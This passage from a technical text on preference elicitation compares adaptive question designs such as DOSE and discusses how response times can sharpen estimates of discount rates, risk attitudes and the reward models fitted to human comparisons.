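These figures probably make both methods look better than they are. Ahn and colleagues excluded people whose estimates were unusually uncertain, including 71 of the 808 online participants, and these people's noisy answers cause the most trouble. Participants may also have remembered their answers when they repeated a method during the same visit. This would especially affect the adaptive method, which often gave the same person the same few questions in each session. The comparison across the month mostly avoids this problem.

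High agreement also depends partly on how much people differ from each other, so the spread of each estimate is more useful to an elicitor interested in one person. On the first visit, the standard deviation of the estimated logarithm of the discount rate was 0.12 for the adaptive method and 0.41 for binary search. For someone like the person in the running example, these correspond to uncertainties of about £2.60 and £8.70 in their indifference point. These numbers assume that the hyperbolic model with logistic noise is correct.

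The most informative questions were also difficult. The adaptive method often narrowed to a small set of questions in fewer than ten trials and then kept repeating them, which can tire and frustrate people. Ahn and colleagues mixed in some easy questions, accepting less information per answer to make the task more bearable.

Estimates of the noise scale were much less repeatable than those of the discount rate, and Ahn and colleagues had no satisfying explanation. One possible reason is that answers provide little information about the noise scale when the options are nearly tied. Even if all 42 questions were at the best distance from indifference for estimating the noise scale, the standard error would be about 23% of the scale's value.

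### DOSE

Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, used a similar method, Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE), to measure attitudes to risk, loss and delay. According to *Adaptive Experimental Design* (Im, 2025), DOSE assumes a logistic error curve and starts from a uniform distribution over the possible parameters. It estimates both each person's preferences and how consistently they choose, so a surprising answer doesn't permanently rule anything out.

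Chapman and colleagues first tested DOSE on existing data from 120 laboratory participants who each answered 140 questions. Using only 20 of those questions per person, chosen by DOSE, they recovered most of the information in all 140. They then simulated 10,000 people with similar preferences, and DOSE's estimates were at least twice as close to the true values as those from two standard methods. One was a price list, which shows many choices in a table, and the other was a menu of lotteries from which people pick one.

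In a survey of 2,000 people in the United States, repeated six months later, DOSE gave more stable estimates of risk and time preferences than price lists did. Price-list estimates were less stable among people who chose less consistently, but DOSE estimates were not, which suggests that DOSE filters out some of the noise.

Allowing for noise also changed a substantive result. In the DOSE estimates, people with higher cognitive ability were less averse to risk, while the price lists showed no significant relationship. When the researchers restricted the price-list data to people whom DOSE had identified as consistent, a similar relationship appeared.

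The starting distribution needs some care because random answers carry little information, so the estimate for someone who answers at random will stay near the middle of that distribution. Repeated estimates could then agree closely while revealing almost nothing about the person. Chapman and colleagues found that removing people who seemed to rush made little difference to the overall results, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this problem for individuals.

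| Method | Number of questions | Treatment of errors | Agreement when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-question delay task | 5 | treats every answer as correct | no rigorous test by 2020, according to Ahn and colleagues |
| Binary search at seven delays | 42 | fits a logistic curve afterwards | 0.89–0.95 in one visit, mostly below 0.8 after a month |
| Adaptive design | 42, or 20 online | estimates the noise scale during the questions | 0.96–0.98 in one visit, about 0.8 after a month |
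| DOSE | 20 in tests on laboratory data | estimates each person's consistency during the questions | more stable than price lists over six months |

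## Using response times to estimate preferences

Most elicitation methods record which option a person chose but not how long they took. People slow down when the options are nearly tied, so response time also contains information about the utility gap between them, and software can easily record it.

*Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) gives the example of Anne and Bob, who choose between 25 dollars today and 40 dollars in two weeks. Both take the 40 dollars, but Anne decides in 5 seconds and Bob in 10. Bob's slower choice suggests that he is closer to indifference, so Anne is probably more patient.

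In principle, an elicitor could infer preferences from response times alone, without seeing the choices. Suppose Anne and Bob each take 5 seconds over this question and nobody sees their answers. The elicitor then raises the later sum to 50 dollars, and Bob answers in 4 seconds but Anne takes 6. The increase made the decision easier for Bob, so he must already have favoured waiting, and harder for Anne, so she must have favoured the money today. This reasoning works perfectly only if nothing except the utility gap affects response times.

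### Ranking people by speed

Konovalov and Krajbich tested the idea on response times from real people. In one experiment, 61 people first decided whether to accept a gamble with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $7.50. Among the 44 who refused, those who refused faster tended to be more averse to losses over all 30 questions, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The 17 who accepted showed a similar correlation, but with so few people it could easily be due to chance. The correlation among those who refused is impressive for a single question, but it gives only a rough estimate of any one person's loss aversion.

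They also looked at extreme questions, to which most people gave the same answer. Among people who gave the popular answer, median response times on up to ten such questions correlated at 0.50 to 0.84 with preference parameters estimated from all their choices.

Finally, they estimated the parameters from response times alone in two ways. First, they fitted a drift-diffusion model to the times. Second, they took each person's slowest 10% of answers, calculated the parameter value that would make the two options in each question equally good, and averaged those values. For example, someone with a hyperbolic discount rate of 2% a day values 25 dollars today and 40 dollars in 30 days equally, so a long hesitation over that question suggests a rate near 2%. The table shows how well each method's estimates correlated with estimates from choices.

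| Type of choice | People | Questions each | Time limit | Drift-diffusion model | Slowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles with possible losses | 39 | 276 | none | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Money today or later | 41 | 216 | 3 seconds | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Sharing money when the other person gets more | 30 | 48 | 10 seconds | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Sharing money when the other person gets less | 30 | 72 | 10 seconds | 0.52 | 0.56 |

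The simpler method did better every time. Very slow answers occur almost only near a tie, while quick ones can occur at any utility gap, so the slowest answers best indicate where the tie is. However, averaging them pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

Slow answers were also less stable. When people were asked the same question about delayed money twice, their median time for the first answer was 1.36 seconds if they later reversed it and 1.17 seconds if they repeated it. For gambles, the medians were 2.36 and 1.40 seconds. An elicitor running a binary search could therefore recheck slow answers, though the slowest tend to come when the two options are nearly tied, and a mistake there does little harm.

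### Revealing a preference without assuming symmetric noise

Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between x and y and picks x 60% of the time. If the noise is logistic or normal, this means they prefer x. But the 60% measures only how often x seemed better at the moment of choice, not by how much. Without that assumption about the noise, y could have higher average utility if x usually seems slightly better and y occasionally seems far better.

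*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) defines the preferred option as the one with the higher average utility. It shows that choice frequencies alone can never identify that option without assumptions about the shape of the noise. In one example, a person chooses between 1 euro for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20 euros. The utility of m euros is m<sup>α</sup>, and α is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 for each choice. The person chooses the gamble only when α is above 1, which happens 40% of the time. But the gamble's advantage in utility reaches 2.31 at the top of the range, while the sure euro's advantage never exceeds 0.83. The gamble's average utility is 0.05 higher, so it is the preferred option even though the person usually chooses the sure euro.

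This example depends on the units of utility. The formula m<sup>α</sup> always gives 1 euro a utility of 1. If we rescale utility so that 20 euros always has a utility of 1, every choice stays the same, but the sure euro's utility is on average about 0.05 higher than the other option's. We can't tell from choices which scale is right. Response times can help if people answer faster when they perceive a larger difference in utility at that moment.

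Let p be the share of choices that go to x, and let F<sub>x</sub>(t) and F<sub>y</sub>(t) be the shares of x answers and y answers that take no longer than t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has at least as high an average utility as y if

pF<sub>x</sub>(t) ≥ (1 − p)F<sub>y</sub>(t) for every t.

We can conclude that someone prefers x if, whatever time limit we set, they choose x within it at least as often as they choose y. Suppose that in 100 trials someone chooses x 60 times and y 40 times. If they give 20 x answers and 10 y answers within the first second, and x stays ahead at every other time limit, they prefer x. If they instead give 10 x answers and 15 y answers within the first second, the test is inconclusive, because they may favor y in fewer trials but by larger margins.

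The proof matches each time limit to a gap. If people answer within t seconds exactly when the momentary gap is larger than some v, the condition says that x is ahead by more than v at least as often as y is. The average gap is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> [P(x ahead by more than v) − P(y ahead by more than v)] dv,

which can't be negative if the difference in brackets never is. The elicitor doesn't need to know how quickly response times fall as the gap grows, only that they do fall.

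Symmetric noise always produces data that meet the condition for the preferred option, and so does the drift-diffusion model, even when its bound falls over time. An elicitor who believes the noise is logistic therefore reaches the usual conclusion, and one who wrongly believes it is symmetric may avoid a mistake.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options that the person has never compared. Suppose someone chooses z over x 80% of the time and z over y 60% of the time. These shares imply that the person prefers y to x only if both comparisons are equally noisy, and the comparison with y might be noisier. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the right measure of how far z is ahead is the time at percentile (1 − p)/p among the answers that favour z, where p is now the share that do. This is the 25th percentile for x and the 67th for y. If these times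 are 2 seconds for x and 1.5 seconds for y, the shorter time for y means that z is further ahead of y than of x, so the person prefers x to y.

### Dividing choices by times

A stronger assumption about how people decide gives a simple estimate of the gap itself. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses the drift-diffusion model with a fixed bound. Score each answer as 1 if the person takes the money today and −1 if they wait. With u as the advantage of the money today and a as the bound, the average score is tanh(au) and the average decision time is (a/u) tanh(au). Dividing the first by the second cancels the tanh terms and leaves

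average score / average decision time = u/a.

The ratio is proportional to the utility gap for gaps of any size. The bound a is usually unknown, but it doesn't affect which option has the higher estimated utility or where the two are tied.

Suppose the person in the running example has a = 2 and each pound of utility gap adds 0.1 to u, as before. The elicitor makes two offers, both easy questions.

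| Offer today | Average score | Average decision time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pounds | −0.999 | 1.00 seconds | −1.0 |
| 80 pounds | 0.964 | 1.93 seconds | 0.5 |

The ratio rises by 1.5 over 30 pounds, or 0.05 per pound, so it reaches zero at 70 pounds, 10 pounds below the higher offer. The elicitor has found the indifference point without asking about a near tie.

These are long-run averages. With 25 answers to each offer, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.20 pounds. The choices would most likely be 25 refusals and 25 acceptances, and from these alone the elicitor would learn only that the indifference point is between 50 and 80 pounds.

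### Why times help most on easy questions

On easy questions, choices barely vary. The person would refuse either 50 or 40 pounds almost every time. But their average decision time falls from 1.00 seconds at 50 pounds to 0.67 seconds at 40, which distinguishes a gap of 20 pounds from one of 30.

Near a tie, the choices contain nearly all the information, because decision times level off there and can't show which option the person favours. The table compares how many answers the elicitor needs to estimate the gap with a standard error of one pound, assuming they know the bound and how u depends on the gap.

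| Gap in pounds | Average decision time | Answers needed, choices only | Answers needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 seconds | 25 | 25 |
| 2.5 | 3.7 seconds | 32 | 27 |
| 5 | 3.0 seconds | 60 | 33 |
| 10 | 1.9 seconds | 354 | 52 |
| 20 | 1.0 seconds | about 18,600 | 100 |

In this model, a choice and its response time together provide information in proportion to the average decision time. The last column therefore amounts to about 100 seconds of thought, whatever the gap. An elicitor who records response times doesn't need to search for near ties to use a person's thinking time well, although easy questions still mean more reading and clicking because the person must answer more of them.

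*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* tested the estimator with three data sets. In one, 42 people chose between gambles over foods. In another, 31 people compared 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack. The third contained 39 people's food choices, which Fudenberg and colleagues also analysed. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's real choices and response times, then tested the estimator on new answers and times simulated from that model.

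The task was to find a simulated person's favourite option within a fixed number of seconds. Using response times along with choices led to fewer wrong recommendations than using choices alone in all three data sets. A choice-only method that deliberately asked about near ties did worst, because those questions take longer to answer and the software can't reliably identify them before it knows the person's preferences.

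The simulations show that the estimator works when people behave as the model assumes. They can't show how much it would gain from real people's response times, which depend on more than their preferences.

### Estimators for questions asked only once

Dividing averages is straightforward when each question has many answers, but elicitors often ask each question once. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, avoid the need for repetition by fitting all the questions together. If z is the score of an answer, t its time and g the ratio that a set of preference parameters predicts for that question, their method chooses the parameters that minimise the average of

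tg²/2 − zg.

For a single repeated question, this is smallest when g equals the average score divided by the average time. With many different questions, the method combines them without needing a separate average for each. It still works if people start each decision with a random lean towards one option, provided the leans average to zero. It also applies to race models, in which evidence for each option accumulates separately and the first option to reach its bound wins.

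Echenique and colleagues tested the method on real people's choices and response times. One hundred people had each made about 141 choices between money now and 10 dollars later. The researchers fitted each person's first 100 choices and predicted the rest. The average error rate was 6.3% with response times and 7.5% without, a small improvement of about half a choice in 40.

Including response times also raised the estimated patience of almost 90% of participants. Echenique and colleagues trust these estimates more because the model with times predicted choices better. However, the model seems to overestimate how much people's times vary. About 95% of observed times were within one standard deviation of the predicted average, which the researchers regard as accurate, but only about 70–85% should be that close under the drift-diffusion model. This may be because reading and clicking add to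 the average time without adding much variation.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) addresses a related problem in training AI systems on human preferences. Developers often fit a reward model, a neural network that predicts how much people will like an output, to choices between pairs of outputs. Most pairs appear only once, so developers have to estimate each pair's average response time from other pairs. If this estimate is 20% too high, dividing by it makes the estimated utility gap about 17% too small.

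Their solution starts with a rough estimate of the gap, for example from choices alone, and uses it to correct for error in the average response time. The remaining error is roughly the product of the two original errors. If the rough estimate is 10% too high and the average time is 20% too high, the final estimate is about 1.7% too high. Statisticians call a method with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

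In their experiments, this method beat both using choices alone and using response times without the correction. However, all the response times were simulated, even in a test with images from a real data set. Another AI model scored the images, and the researchers generated both the choices and the times from its scores.

### Using only the order of the times

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions about response times. It sorts each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains a reward model to predict larger utility gaps for the faster ones. If someone takes 1.2 seconds to choose A over B and 2.3 seconds to choose C over D, the model should predict a larger gap between A and B than between C and D. The method doesn't specify how much larger, and it never compares one person's times with another's.

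The method treats each sorted list as a series of draws, in which the chance that a comparison comes next is proportional to e<sup>gap</sup>. It adds a dummy item with a gap of zero at the end of every list, which pushes the predicted gaps to agree with the choices. When a list has only one comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so developers can mix timed and untimed answers.

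In simulations where people worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of the Bradley–Terry model using 61–83% as much data. Shuffling the simulated response times removed the advantage, which confirms that it came from the times. In a test with language models, Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how much annotators agreed, not by response time.

### When people's preferences differ

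*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences (2026)* notes that a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled answers from people with different preferences doesn't recover their average utilities, even with unlimited data. The model's ranking converges to the Borda rule's, which counts how often each option beats the others.

Suppose three quarters of a group prefer A to B by 2.50 pounds and one quarter prefer B by 20 pounds. With logistic noise and s = 2.5, about 55% of the answers favour A, although B is worth about 3.10 pounds more on average. Response times can show the stronger preference for B, because the people who prefer B answer much faster, but dividing the group's average score by its average time would still favour A. Calculating the ratio for each person and then averaging the ratios correctly favours B, but it requires several answers from each person.

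The 2026 paper aims to estimate this average gap from times and choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling (2026)* applies a similar idea to a model that must adapt to a new person from a few examples. It proves that the model can't adapt to every possible person from choices alone, but can if response times are added. Both arguments are mathematical and assume that people follow the drift-diffusion model, so neither establishes how informative human response times are.

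Averaging across people also requires a judgement about how much weight to give each person's preferences. If one person processes evidence twice as fast as another, the same gap in pounds will look twice as large in the faster person's answers. Averaging the ratios would then give that person's preferences twice the weight.

### Other reasons for fast and slow answers

Reading takes time that has nothing to do with preferences. If each decision in the running example included an extra second of reading and the elicitor did not subtract it, the indifference point estimated from the offers of 50 and 80 pounds would be 68.10 pounds instead of 70. The extra second is a larger share of the response time for quicker answers, so it makes large gaps look too small. Ignoring this time made little difference in the simulations with three data sets, but the task there was only to find the best option,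 and the extra time was the same for every question.

Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat reading time as constant for pictures, but that it can vary with the text in language tasks. Someone may take a minute to choose between two long essays and still strongly prefer one. Comparing times only among texts of similar length, as ResponseRank allows, would reduce this problem.

Distraction can cause larger errors. Suppose someone answers an offer of 50 pounds 25 times. 24 of the answers average one second, but the person checks their phone during the other and takes 60 seconds. The overall average rises to 3.4 seconds, and the estimated gap falls from 20 pounds to 6. For the snack data, the researchers dropped times more than five standard deviations above the average. That rule works with the roughly 170 answers each person gave, but it can't remove anything from a set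 of 25, where no value can be more than 4.9 standard deviations above the average. Using only the order of the times limits the error from one long pause. Konovalov and Krajbich's method is especially vulnerable to such pauses because it uses the slowest answers, although the laboratory setting and time limits probably protected most of their data.

In a search that moves closer to a tie as it goes on, later questions should take longer to answer, but people also get faster with practice. For this reason, Konovalov and Krajbich excluded their adaptive experiment when estimating preferences from response times alone. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments (2025)* points out that the standard drift-diffusion model can't represent changes in speed or caution as people learn. Asking questions in random order helps, but an adaptive search can't freely reorder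 its questions.

Comparisons like the one between Anne and Bob are weaker because some people answer faster than others. In the drift-diffusion model, a careful person with a bound of 2 takes one second on average when the gap is 20 pounds, and so does a hasty person with a bound of 1 who is exactly indifferent. A few easy questions can show how fast each person usually answers. Konovalov and Krajbich fitted a separate bound and speed for each person, which raised the correlations in three of the four sets of choices. But the fit failed for some people, including 16 of the 39 in the study of delayed money.

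A long delay can also mean that the options are hard to compare rather than nearly equal. People who know they are being timed may hurry or stall to hide how much they care, and Konovalov and Krajbich warn that customers could do this.

Simple rules cause the opposite problem, because people who follow them can answer fast without a strong preference. Suppose someone is exactly indifferent between a gamble and a sure sum. Half the time they take the sure sum automatically in half a second, and the other half they deliberate for four seconds and choose at random. They therefore take the sure sum 75% of the time. An elicitor who assumed logistic noise with s = 2.5 would infer from the choices alone that they prefer it by about 2.70 pounds. Dividing the average score by the average time gives 4.40 pounds. The response times make the estimate worse because fast answers raise it even when they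 come from habit.
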